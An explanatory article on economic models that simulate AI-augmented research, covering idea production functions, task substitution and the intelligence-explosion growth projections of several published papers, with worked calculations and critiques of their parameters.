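# Simulations of AI-augmented research and the economic growth they predict

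## What does a simulation of AI-assisted research calculate?

Simulations of AI-augmented research are economic models in which artificial intelligence (AI) does part of the work of producing new ideas. They come from growth theory, the branch of economics that studies why output per person rises over decades. Since the 1990s, most growth theorists have held that it rises because people discover better ways of making things, and that a discovery, unlike a machine, can be used by every firm at once. A simulation calculates how much research an economy does, how much technology improves as a result and how much more the economy can then produce. It repeats the calculation for each year as AI takes over more of the research. Published predictions range from a few tenths of a percentage point of growth a year to infinite output within a decade, but the models share most of their algebra, beginning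 with one short equation.

### The idea production function

Economists usually measure the level of technology by total factor productivity (TFP), the output that an economy gets from each combined unit of labour and capital. An idea production function relates growth in that level to research:

g = a · S^λ · A^(−β)

Here g is the yearly growth rate of technology, A is the current level of technology, and S is research effort, meaning the number of researchers or the number that a research budget could hire. The constant a only sets the scale, and modellers choose it so that the equation reproduces actual growth in the starting year.

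The exponent λ, the duplication parameter, determines how much faster ideas arrive when research effort rises. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles g. If λ is 3/4, doubling it multiplies g by about 1.7, because some of the added researchers repeat one another's work. The exponent β, the diminishing-returns parameter, determines how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances. If β is 3.1 and the number of researchers stays the same, g falls to less than an eighth of its value when technology doubles.

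In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) call this the Jones law of motion, after a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, and point out that older theories are special cases of it. Setting both exponents to zero makes growth a constant that research cannot influence. Setting λ to 1 and β to 0 gives Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which a constant number of researchers keeps technology growing at a constant rate indefinitely. Many papers write the equation for the yearly gain in technology, dA/dt, instead of the growth rate, with an exponent φ on A that equals 1 − β.

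The long-run behaviour follows from asking how g itself changes. By the equation, g rises in proportion to λ times the growth rate of research effort and falls in proportion to β times g. When technology is growing fast, the second term outweighs the first and pulls g down; when technology is growing slowly, the first term pushes g up. Growth settles where the two cancel:

g = (λ / β) × growth rate of S = r × growth rate of S

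The ratio r, called the returns to research, is the percentage by which technology eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%. A balanced growth path is a steady state in which every quantity grows at a constant rate.

### What the economy-wide numbers give

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured both sides of the equation for the United States. They based research effort on national investment in intellectual property, which is mostly research and development (R&D) spending but includes software, books and films. They divided this by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college to approximate how many researchers the money could have hired. This measure rose 23-fold from the 1930s, or 4.3% a year, while TFP growth stayed level or drifted downwards. Growth per researcher therefore fell by a factor of 41. They calculate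 that the country must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same rate.

These trends give β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1% rise in technology. If growth per researcher falls by about 5% a year while technology rises by about 1.5%, β is a little over 3. The 2017 working paper estimates it at 3.4. Later modellers take a figure of about 3.1 from the journal version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), so *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) uses an r of about 0.32, which is 1 divided by 3.1. With research effort growing at a rounded 4% a year, the rule gives 0.32 × 4%, or about 1.3% a year. This is close to actual TFP growth, but the match is not independent evidence for the theory, because β was estimated from the same growth record.

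The historical record also determines only r, the ratio of λ to β. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes that λ is 3/4 and β is 2.4, which gives an r of 0.31, nearly the same as setting λ to 1 and β to 3.1. The two choices give different growth rates only when research effort departs from its old trend. With the lower λ, a sudden rise in effort causes a smaller jump in growth, and the jump takes longer to fade.

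Estimates of β for single technologies vary widely. Bloom and colleagues obtain 0.2 for computer chips, values as high as 7.2 for corn yields and, on one of their two measures of cotton research, a negative value, meaning that ideas got easier to find. Erdil and colleagues add that economists infer TFP itself from a model. An economist who attributes part of past growth to a better allocation of workers and capital attributes less of it to ideas, and so estimates a lower r. An r of 0.32 is a sensible starting point for the economy as a whole but a weak guide to any one field.

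### Why more researchers raise the level and not the growth rate

Suppose a country doubled its researchers overnight and their number then kept growing by 4% a year. With λ at 1 and β at 3.1, technology growth would jump from 1.3% to 2.6% a year. As technology advanced and ideas became harder to find, growth would fall to 1.9% after ten years, 1.6% after 25 and 1.4% after 50. Eventually it would return to 1.3%, with technology about 25% higher (2 raised to the power 0.32) than it would have been without the doubling. Economists call this a level effect. The doubling would have a growth effect, meaning a permanent change in the growth rate, only if β were zero, as in Romer's model. Bloom and colleagues regard the fall in research productivity as strong evidence against that case.

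In this arithmetic, a one-off addition of AI researchers has the same effect as a one-off doubling of human researchers. AI can do more than that because, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) write in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, capital accumulates with output whereas labour does not. A richer economy can build more computers but does not produce more people, and if computers do research, they find ideas that make the economy richer still.

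The size of this feedback depends on how much of research the machines do. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) research uses both capital and labour. Write κ for the exponent on capital, μ for the exponent on labour and n for the growth rate of the number of people. Steady growth requires β · g = κ × (growth of capital) + μ · n. Capital grows as fast as output, and so at g + n. Solving for g gives

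g = (κ + μ) · n / (β − κ)

Capital's exponent, κ, appears twice in the growth formula. It adds to research input, and it is subtracted from β, which measures diminishing returns. The subtraction represents the feedback. If β is 3.1 and the exponents on capital and labour sum to 1, long-run growth is 0.32 times n when people do all the research, 0.38 times n when capital carries half the weight, and 0.48 times n when capital carries all of it. On these figures, fully automating research would make long-run growth about 50% faster. Growth would not accelerate forever, because in this model that happens only if κ exceeds β.

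The result changes if machines also replace people in ordinary production. Every input except ideas can then grow with output, and extra output also raises technology. *Explosive growth from AI automation* calculates that, with r at 0.32, growth can keep accelerating even if returns to the inputs an economy can accumulate are as low as 0.68. A 1% rise in output eventually raises output by 0.32% through new ideas, so those inputs have to supply only the remaining 0.68%. Trammell and Korinek likewise conclude that automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating R&D alone might not.

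### Self-improvement, and two words that are easy to confuse

The tightest feedback arises when the AI works on itself. The mathematician I. J. Good suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". In its simplest form the idea is a single equation,

dS/dt = S^(1−β)

where S is the AI's own level, which now serves both as the research effort and as the thing that research improves. For this one equation β means the diminishing returns that remain after the modeller has credited the AI's growing contribution to research. Its sign decides everything. The table starts S at 1 and follows it through time, in arbitrary units, for three values.

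| Time | β = 0.5 (fading) | β = 0 (exponential) | β = −0.5 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4 |
| 1.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.4 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

If β is above zero, the AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. If β is zero, every doubling takes the same time. If β is below zero, each doubling takes less time than the last, and infinitely many of them fit into a finite time.

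The full idea production function gives the same result. If AI supplies all the research effort, the growth rate is proportional to S^(λ−β), so self-improvement fades when r is below 1, stays exponential when r equals 1 and becomes hyperbolic when r is above 1. An r of 0.32 is far below 1, though estimates for AI software in particular are higher.

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate keeps rising in such a way that the model reaches infinity at a finite date, called a singularity. No real economy can do this, so a singularity shows only that something left out of the equations must take over before that date. Explosive growth refers to speed, and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, uses the term for world output growing by more than 30% a year. An economy growing at a steady 35% is explosive but not hyperbolic. An economy that starts at 2% a year, and whose growth rate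 is proportional to the 0.1 power of its size, is hyperbolic, but it would take about 467 years to reach 30% growth and another 33 to reach its singularity.

### How tasks combine

So far research effort has been a single quantity. Most simulations break it into tasks, such as reading the literature, running experiments and checking results, and let AI take over a fraction f of them, the automation share. If each automated task receives an amount of work M and each remaining human task an amount H, total research effort is

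S = [ f · M^ρ + (1 − f) · H^ρ ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The parameter σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to the Cobb-Douglas form, M^f · H^(1−f), and total effort can rise without limit if M does. When σ is below 1, the scarcest task limits the total. If f is one half and machines do 100 times as much work on their half, total effort rises tenfold when σ is 1. When σ is 0.5, it slightly less than doubles, and it would never quite double however fast the machines became. The human half is then a bottleneck task, which limits output because it still depends on slowly improving human labour. When σ is above 1, machines can make up for missing people altogether.

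### The common ancestor

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a chapter by the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, who wrote the 1995 equation, was the first to combine tasks, machines that accumulate and an idea production function in the form that later simulations use. The chapter treats AI as the latest stage of an automation that began with the spinning jenny and the steam engine. It uses William Baumol's observation that sectors with fast productivity growth shrink as a share of the economy while slow ones grow, so that overall growth depends on what is essential and hard to improve.

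When machines take over only part of research, the chapter's result depends on σ. If σ is below 1 and the automated share of tasks rises once and then stays constant, the number of researchers still limits growth, so automation raises the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. If σ equals 1, the same one-time rise increases the long-run growth rate. If σ is above 1, capital accumulation produces infinite income in finite time, even without further automation. Aghion and colleagues take this last result as one reason to think that σ below 1 is the natural case.

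Automation that never stops can raise long-run growth even when σ is below 1. Suppose that each year AI takes over a constant fraction of the research tasks that people still do. The same researchers then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks, so the number of people per remaining task grows exponentially. The long-run growth rate of technology is the growth this concentration adds to effective research plus the growth in researchers, all divided by β. For example, if σ is 0.5 and AI takes over 2% of the remaining tasks a year, concentration adds 4% a year to effective research. If the number of researchers also grows by 4% a year and β is 3.1, technology grows at a steady 2.6% a year instead of 1.3%.

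In the third case, full automation, the chapter distinguishes two kinds of growth explosion. If machines perform every task in producing goods while technology keeps improving at a constant rate, the growth rate rises without bound but stays finite at every date. If machines perform every task in producing ideas and β is below 1, output reaches infinity at a finite date. The economy-wide estimate of β, 3.1, is above that threshold.

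The chapter's most surprising result is that a singularity does not require full automation. With σ equal to 1, and with α for the automated share of tasks in producing goods and η for the weight of technology in producing them, the condition is

η / (1 − α) × f / β > 1

Aghion and colleagues illustrate it with half the tasks automated in each sector and β at one half, where any η above one half suffices. With half the tasks still automated but β at 3.1 and η at 1, the value is 0.32, far below the threshold. Charles Jones has marked the last step of the printed proof as wrong in his own copy of the chapter, but he credits Philip Trammell with a correct proof, so the result still holds.

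After deriving the explosions, Aghion and colleagues list what might prevent them. Some essential tasks may prove hard to automate. Good ideas may run out, since searching better does not create more of them to find. Physical limits may constrain growth. Computing speed has risen by a factor of about 10^11 since the Second World War without any acceleration in economic growth, and thermodynamics caps the efficiency of power plants. Firms may also have little reason to pay for the human part of the work if they expect a rival's machine to supersede their invention almost at once. These objections are about which values of σ, β and f describe the world, not about the algebra, and the chapter does not settle them.

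Simulated growth depends heavily on the pace of automation. In one simulation of goods production, AI takes over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, with no other technical progress. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of income although almost no tasks are left for them. In another, machines also improve by 2% a year, and automation follows whatever path keeps capital's share of income constant. Growth speeds up for as long as the automation lasts. Aghion and colleagues assumed both automation paths, and they write that economists do not yet know enough to derive one.

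Later models use modified versions of this framework. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), for example, builds on the Jones equation, ranks tasks by how much computation they require and sets σ to 1 for goods production. As in the chapter, sufficient automation then leads to infinite output at a finite date.

### The steps of a simulation

Whatever its authors change, an exercise of this kind goes through the same steps.

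1. The modeller chooses the equations: an idea production function, a rule for combining tasks and a rule for how output turns into new machines. The choice of form matters as well as the numbers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a variant in which growth depends on the logarithm of research effort and ideas never get harder to find.
2. The modeller sets the parameters (λ, β, σ and the share of output that goes into investment) from historical data where such data exist and by judgement where they do not, and picks the constant a to match growth in the starting year.
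3. The modeller chooses an automation path, which fixes how f rises over time. Some models derive it from a forecast of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI software running on it. In others it is an outright assumption.
4. The computer runs the model forward. For each year it combines human and machine work into S, obtains g, raises A by that percentage, computes output, sets part of the output aside for new machines and starts again with the larger stock.
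5. The modeller runs the same equations without AI and compares the two paths. Some authors report the gap in percentage points of yearly growth and others as a ratio of levels. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* translates it into time: after a decade of very fast growth in AI research effort, TFP stands at around 50 times its starting level, which the path without AI, growing at about 1.25% a year, would take more than 300 years to reach.

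## What growth follows if AI only adds researchers?

The simplest simulation keeps the idea production function unchanged, with constant λ and β, and treats AI as extra researchers. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse run it in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought. They measure AI's contribution by the number of human researchers, working remotely, who would achieve the same results. Their calculation starts at parity, when AI adds as much to research as doubling the number of human researchers would. They expect parity within two decades, but the calculation doesn't depend on the date.

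In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, research effort rises fivefold every year for ten years after parity, making it about ten million times larger. This rate is based on a forecast that the software efficiency of AI will improve 2.5-fold a year and the computing power available to run it will double each year, while training runs stop growing. In their aggressive scenario, effort rises 25-fold a year. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

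### The calculation step by step

Set both research effort and technology to 1 at parity, so that effort after t years is 5^t. The idea production function then becomes

growth rate of A = g₀ · 5^(λt) · A^(−β)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. Adding up this growth from parity to year t gives an exact formula for the level of technology:

A^β = 1 + β · g₀ · (5^(λt) − 1) / (λ · ln 5)

With λ at 1, β at 3.1 and initial growth of 1.3%, the formula reduces to A^3.1 = 1 + 0.04 × (5^t − 1) / 1.61, where 1.61 is approximately the natural logarithm of 5. The last column of the table shows how long the economy would take to reach each level at 1.3% growth a year.

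| Years after parity | Research effort | Growth rate at that moment | Technology (TFP) | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.3% | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 6% | 1.03 | 2 |
| 2 | 25 | 20% | 1.16 | 12 |
| 3 | 125 | 40% | 1.6 | 35 |
| 5 | 3,125 | 51% | 4.1 | 108 |
| 10 | 9.8 million | 52% | 55 | 308 |

Little happens in the first year, because effort takes time to build up and each year's discoveries add to a level that is still close to 1. Growth then climbs quickly and levels off at r times the growth rate of effort, as on any balanced growth path. If effort rises fivefold each year, its continuous growth rate is 161%. With r = 0.32, TFP then grows at a continuous rate of 52%, or 68% a year.

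Growth stops accelerating at that point because the modeller fixes the path of research effort in advance. A richer economy does not buy more computers in this exercise, so there is no feedback to produce a singularity. The extra effort permanently raises the level of output but raises its growth rate only temporarily. If effort stopped rising after the tenth year, growth would fall from 52% to about 20% within a year and to 3% within ten years.

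MacAskill and Moorhouse solve the equation numerically with λ = 3/4, β = 2.4 and initial growth of 1.25%, and find a 50-fold rise in TFP, equal to more than 300 years of ordinary progress. A simulation in one-year steps gives a rise of about 49-fold if it applies the effort reached at the end of each year to the whole year. The exact formula, in which effort rises smoothly, gives about 33-fold. The difference is smaller when measured in years of ordinary progress, since a 33-fold rise still represents about 280 years.

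There is a reason why the number of years is so stable. Before parity the economy is on a balanced growth path, where β · g₀ equals λ × 4%. If one measures the gain in years of ordinary progress, β therefore cancels out, and after ten years the formula comes very close to

years of progress = 402 − 92/λ

The 402 comes from effort growing about 40 times as fast as usual for ten years. The second term is the loss from the slow start. Changing the estimate of β does not alter the number of years, but it changes the TFP level a great deal. The growth rate of effort matters most, followed by λ.

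### How much depends on λ

Lowering λ to 0.5 has different effects depending on what else changes, as the exact formula shows.

| λ | β | Initial growth | TFP after ten years | Years of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 1.3% | 55 | 308 |
| 3/4 | 2.4 | 1.25% | 33 | 279 |
| 1/2 | 3.1 | 1.3% | 5 | 126 |
| 1/2 | 3.1 | 0.65% | 4 | 217 |
| 1/2 | 1.55 | 1.3% | 17 | 217 |

Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 and changing nothing else cuts the ten-year gain in TFP from 55-fold to about fivefold. But that combination contradicts the historical record, because with λ at 0.5, β at 3.1 and effort growing by 4% a year, steady growth would be 0.65%, half of what the United States achieved. If a modeller accepts the slower starting growth, TFP rises about fourfold. It is better to lower β to 1.55 as well, which keeps r at its historical 0.32 and gives a 17-fold gain. Lowering both parameters therefore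 removes about two thirds of the TFP gain but less than a third of the years of progress.

The evidence on λ is thin. The 3/4 value comes from a robustness check by Bloom and colleagues, who chose it as an example and did not estimate it. In their main results they set λ to 1, partly because they measure effort by spending, which already gives less weight to less talented, lower-paid researchers. They report no consensus on the right value and note that one earlier economist considered values above 1, reasoning that researchers benefit from one another's presence. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite separate evidence that λ is above 0.5.

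MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate could be too high or too low. Bloom and colleagues suggest that duplication is worse when research doubles within a year than when it grows gradually, and a fivefold yearly rise is far more abrupt than anything in their data. But Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, argue that much of the historical decline in research productivity arose because the ablest people became researchers first, so average ability fell as the profession expanded. Copies of an AI system do not get less able as their number rises, so MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that λ for AI is closer to 1, which would make their estimate too low. The correction may be smaller than they think, because Bloom and colleagues' spending measure already removes part of the decline in ability.

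### If returns to effort keep shrinking

A constant λ implies that the ten-millionth AI researcher suffers from duplication in the same proportion as the tenth. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a harsher possibility, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. Suppose that AI researchers first take on the work that many of them can do at once. What remains is work that has to happen in sequence, such as waiting for one experiment before designing the next, and further researchers add almost nothing to it. To represent this, they replace the power of S with a logarithm and drop the assumption that ideas get harder to find:

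g = θ · ln S

The units are chosen so that, at the start, a 1% rise in effort raises the growth rate by 0.75%, as in the main case. After a ten-million-fold rise in effort, growth reaches 19.6% a year, about 13 times the initial 1.5%. At that point, another 1% rise in effort raises the growth rate by only 0.06%.

They write that this is close enough to a tenfold acceleration that "the case no longer seems clear", especially once ideas get harder to find again. The case looks weaker still over the whole decade, because growth reaches 19.6% only at the end. The decade yields about 70 years of ordinary progress, or about 40 if β returns to 2.4. A no less plausible curve for the returns to research effort thus cuts the prediction from about three centuries of progress to less than one. Nobody has observed research effort rising fast enough to tell which curve is right.

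### Experiments and equipment

Research also needs laboratories, materials and people to handle them, and some of it, such as a drug trial, takes a fixed amount of time. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress. They split research effort into cognitive labour C and physical inputs P, which include both equipment and manual work:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

The 0.7 weight on cognitive labour is roughly labour's share of R&D spending in US National Science Foundation data. If physical inputs do not grow, raising the growth rate tenfold takes about 80 times as much cognitive labour, compared with about 22 times if cognitive labour is the only input. In the ten-year calculation, including physical inputs lowers the TFP gain from 33-fold to about eightfold, which equals 170 years of ordinary progress.

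That result depends on the Cobb-Douglas form, where σ is 1 and enough thinking can always make up for missing equipment. If σ were 0.5, with the same weights and fixed physical inputs, unlimited cognitive labour could never raise research effort to more than 3.3 times its starting level. The decade would then produce roughly 18 years of ordinary progress. The same ceiling appears if people still have to do some of the thinking.

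MacAskill and Moorhouse give three replies to the worry about physical inputs. The first is that progress depends on the average across fields, so rapid advances in mathematics, computer science and computational biology could make up for a standstill in medicine or particle physics. But they acknowledge that when a sector becomes very productive and people do not want much more of its product, the sector shrinks as a share of the economy, so its gains count for less in TFP. A decade of research could therefore produce a century's worth of theorems without producing a century's worth of TFP growth.

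They also expect AI to use equipment far better than people do. It could put the equivalent of millions of years of human labour into designing the most informative experiments, reanalyse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations, for example in materials science and biochemistry. High returns would also draw investment into laboratories, move people from thinking to running experiments and eventually bring in robots. In the model's terms, they are claiming that P will grow or that C can replace it. Both effects are reasonable to expect, but they don't estimate how large either would be, and the calculation with σ at 0.5 shows how much the result depends on their size.

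Their last reply is that AI researchers would have advantages no human has. They could be expert in many fields at once, think much faster than people and train on a new branch of mathematics for the equivalent of a million years. These advantages add to the supply of cognitive labour, which is already enormous in the simulation, so they help least where physical inputs hold research back. They would help more if better ideas reduced the number of experiments needed, which again depends on σ.

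From these replies, MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not. To check how much room for error this leaves, they estimate that research effort would have to rise at least 600-fold, or roughly double each year. They round this up to 1,000-fold and multiply by ten to allow for physical constraints. The exact formula requires a larger increase. If effort grows at a steady rate through the decade, it must rise about 2,700-fold when thinking is the only input, and about 80,000-fold with the 0.7 weight and no growth in physical inputs.

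They then compare their requirement of 10,000 with a ten-billion-fold rise in AI research effort, although their conservative scenario gives a ten-million-fold rise. With the corrected figures of ten million and 80,000, the rise in effort exceeds the requirement by a factor of more than 100, instead of a million. Their conclusion still holds under their assumptions about how inputs combine, but with much less room for error in the forecast of effort.

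### Factories and the range of the data

A 50-fold rise in TFP would also not immediately raise production 50-fold, because a new design for a power plant raises output only after someone builds the plant. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat this building as a separate process, an industrial explosion, in which robots and automated factories build more of themselves. They expect it to start gradually because people would have to help build the first machines. In their illustration, factories that can copy themselves in two years, and that use three quarters of their capacity to do so, double in number about every two and a half years. That is very fast by historical standards but slower than the 68% yearly gain in TFP in the calculation above, so for a time much of the new technology would exist only as designs.

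The exercise also assumes that the share of AI computing power devoted to research stays roughly constant. In the revised web version of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse add that they expect a significant fraction of AI resources, but not most, to go to research. A smaller fraction delays parity but doesn't change what happens afterwards, as long as it does not keep shrinking. Lags of a few years between a discovery and its effect on productivity would also delay the fast decade but not prevent it.

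The largest extrapolation is in the equation itself. Bloom and colleagues inferred β from a period in which American research effort rose 23-fold over about eight decades. The simulated effort passes that multiple before the end of the second year, then rises by a further factor of about 400,000. λ and β stay fixed at values that economists fitted to human researchers, who read slowly, specialise narrowly and forget. AI might change how ideas are found as well as how many researchers look for them.

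## What changes if AI alters how ideas are produced?

Some economists have changed the exponents of the idea production function, or the whole equation, to reflect what AI does in a laboratory. The smallest change increases the weight of computers relative to people.

### A larger share for computers

Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, tried to measure that weight. They split research effort into computing power C and the human capital of scientists S:

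g = a · C^κ · S^μ · A^(−β)

A laboratory that minimises its costs in a competitive market spends on each input in proportion to that input's exponent. The fraction of research spending that goes to equipment, called the capital share of research, is therefore κ / (κ + μ). In American university science, this share is between 3% and 20%, depending on the field.

To estimate the exponents for AI, Besiroglu and colleagues collected deep learning models published between 2012 and 2021 for two computer vision tasks, classifying images in the ImageNet dataset and locating objects in images from the MS COCO dataset. For each of the 136 models in their regressions, they estimated the computation used in training and the improvement in accuracy over the models that other papers of the time treated as the standard.

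Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so they converted it to a technology level by dividing the success rate by the error rate. On that scale, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 85% counts as much as a rise from 95% to 96.4%. They measured each team's ability with a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning papers, which reduced the team members' records to the single number that best predicted citations and journal quality. Then, among papers from the same period, they estimated how much progress rose with computation and how much with ability.

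| Task | κ (computing) | μ (human capital) | Capital share | Predicted productivity growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 0.11–0.14 | 0.25–0.35 | 29–31% | 1.6–1.8% |
| Object detection | 0.25 | 0.32–0.35 | 41–44% | 3.1–3.9% |
| Both tasks pooled | 0.15–0.18 | 0.28–0.30 | 34–37% | 2.1–2.4% |

The last column assumes that all research becomes as capital-intensive as computer vision. Growth rises because the stock of computers, unlike the number of scientists, grows with output. A higher κ strengthens this feedback because it makes buying more computers per scientist worthwhile. Besiroglu and colleagues prefer the pooled estimate, which gives productivity growth of 1.7 to 2 times the American average of 1.2% a year between 1948 and 2021.

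The capital share is the only number in this prediction that comes from the computer vision data. Besiroglu and colleagues set μ at 0.4 and β at 0.5, based on their survey of earlier estimates. With those values and population growth of 1% a year, the long-run formula (κ + μ) · n / (β − κ) reproduces their results. Putting the pooled exponents from the table into the formula, instead of setting μ at 0.4, gives growth of only 1.2% to 1.5% a year.

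The choice of β matters more. With β at 0.5, raising the capital share from 15% to 37% more than doubles long-run growth. With the economy-wide estimate of 3.1, the same change raises it by about 40%. Most of that 40% comes from raising κ while μ stays fixed, which makes research respond more strongly to its inputs overall. If the sum of κ and μ stays constant, the gain is about 4%. With β at 0.5, a capital share of about 56% would be enough for growth to accelerate without limit, but at 3.1 no plausible share would.

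Even on the favourable figures, the change would be slow. If productivity growth starts at 1.2% and research computing grows in step with the economy, productivity growth would reach about 1.4% after 50 years and a little under 1.6% after a century. Laboratories can speed this up by shifting their budgets towards computers, as AI developers have done, but they can make that shift only once. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated the new steady state but did not simulate the path to it.

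The data behind these estimates end in 2021, before the current generation of language models, and count only the final training run, not the trial runs before it. Both tasks also have plentiful labelled images, and Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledge that computing may contribute less where data are scarce, as in protein folding before researchers had determined enough structures. They expect their result to generalize because most deep learning systems use similar methods and because performance improves with scale in a similar way for text, images and mathematics.

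### Later evidence on computers and researchers

No later study repeats the estimate of the capital share with recent models. In the closest, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask how easily AI laboratories can replace computing with labour. This elasticity of substitution, σ, determines how the capital share changes as computing gets cheaper. The share rises if σ is above 1, stays constant if it is 1, and falls if it is below 1. Besiroglu and colleagues found values close to 1 in their vision data.

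Whitfill and Wu used 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period, and the laboratories bought far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this implies an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, meaning that computing and labour replace each other easily. But the models also grew, and testing a new idea may require a run close to the size of the largest model. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of σ fell to −0.10. Theory rules out a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

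The least reliable data are on research computing. Whitfill and Wu relied on one press report that put OpenAI's research computing in 2024 at a third of its training computing, and they applied that ratio to every firm and year. The number of large experiments a laboratory could run therefore never varies in their data, and they warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and adds that even data on spending over time would be hard to interpret, because computing prices fall quickly while wages do not. It proposes an experiment in which laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. A cheaper substitute is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing or both.

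### An idea production function for AI

In the models so far, AI does not improve through research of its own. Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, give it a separate idea production function and connect the two. In their main model AI raises the output of each researcher, and general technology in turn raises the output of AI researchers:

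g = (A_AI · S)^λ · A^(−β)

g_AI = (A · S)^λ · A_AI^(−β_AI)

Here A is general technology, A_AI is the level of AI, and S is the number of researchers, which grows at the same rate in both fields. Almeida and colleagues set λ to 0.8. They use Bloom and colleagues' estimates for the whole American economy (3.1) as β and for the semiconductor industry (0.4) as β_AI.

These values determine how strongly the two fields reinforce each other. A 1% rise in AI eventually raises general technology by 0.8/3.1, or 0.26%. A 1% rise in general technology eventually raises AI by 0.8/0.4, or 2%. A 1% gain in AI therefore leads to a further AI gain of 0.52%, then 0.27%, and so on, with a finite total. If the number of researchers grows by 1% a year, general technology settles at 1.6% growth and AI at 5.2%. Without the link to AI, general technology would grow by only 0.26%. The link therefore makes its long-run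 growth about six times as fast in this model, but growth still stops if the number of researchers stops growing.

Growth accelerates without limit when the gain that comes back is 1% or more. Almeida and colleagues explored this case by making one or both difficulty exponents negative, so that ideas get easier to find.

| β | β_AI | Growth in researchers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 | 0.4 | +1% | Steady growth of 1.6%, with AI at 5.2% |
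| 3.1 | 0.4 | −1% | Stagnation |
| 3.1 | −0.4 | −1% | Explosion or stagnation, depending on the start |
| −1 | −2 | +1% | Explosion |
| −1 | −2 | −1% | Explosion, unless growth starts well below 1% |

For the second case, Almeida and colleagues report growth of −1.6%. That number solves their steady-state equations, but the idea production function multiplies positive quantities, so it cannot give a negative growth rate. When the model is simulated forward, growth fades to zero. In the third case, the tipping point is where AI improves by about 1.7% a year and general technology by about 0.2%. If both start slower than that, their growth fades, and if both start faster, it accelerates to infinity even though the number of researchers is shrinking.

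Almeida and colleagues conclude that a growth explosion is not imminent. The OECD's *Will artificial intelligence cause an economic growth explosion?* summarises their finding for general readers, stating that an explosion needs "very unlikely combinations of parameters". In the main model, however, the threshold for an explosion is close to the measured values. With β at 3.1 and λ at 0.8, growth accelerates without limit if β_AI is below 0.21, and Bloom and colleagues' estimate for computer chips is 0.2. Just below the threshold, growth accelerates so gradually that infinite output would still be centuries away. But whether growth explodes at all depends on which of two chip-related estimates a modeller uses for AI software, and neither describes software.

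The simulations for the United States use Census Bureau projections in which population growth falls from 0.5% a year to just below zero by 2100. The long-run growth rate implied by each year's population growth falls from 0.8% to about −0.1% for general technology and from nearly 3% to −0.5% for AI. But in the year-by-year simulation, AI surges for about a decade and then slows, and at the end of the century general technology is still growing by 2.6% a year and AI by 9%.

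The surge is the least reliable part of the simulation. Its size depends on the units in which Almeida and colleagues express the starting stocks of knowledge, because the published equations have no constant that would match the first year to actual growth. They also tried much smaller exponents from literature surveys (0.1 for λ, 0.2 for β and 0.14 for β_AI) and obtained a weaker but longer surge, with long-run growth again following population.

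### Larger research teams and better use of old ideas

Almeida and colleagues also let AI change the exponents themselves. In one version it reduces duplication, because it eliminates dead ends before researchers pursue them. The exponent λ then rises with the level of AI:

λ = ψ · ln A_AI

where ψ measures how strongly AI helps. If the number of researchers grows, so does the growth rate of technology, without limit. The rise is nearly linear, however, so the model never reaches infinity at a finite date. With ψ at 1, β at 3.1, researchers growing by 1% a year and AI by 5%, growth gains about 0.03 percentage points each year, or one point every three decades.

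If the number of researchers is constant, technology grows at a constant multiple of the growth rate of AI. That multiple is ψ · ln S / β according to the equation, although the published solution swaps the two growth rates. If the number of researchers shrinks, λ magnifies the loss, and growth falls towards zero faster than it would without AI. AI also strengthens the effect of a growing population.

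In the remaining version, AI helps people find and combine what others have already discovered. The difficulty exponent for general technology now falls as AI knowledge accumulates relative to general knowledge:

β = 1 − ln(A_AI / A)

Ideas get harder to find while the ratio is below about 2.7 and easier to find above it. A higher ratio speeds up general progress, which raises A and pushes the ratio back down. In the steady state, both kinds of knowledge grow at the same rate, and Almeida and colleagues find no growth explosion caused by AI here. Growth can explode if the economy settles in the range where ideas no longer get harder to find, but population growth is then the cause.

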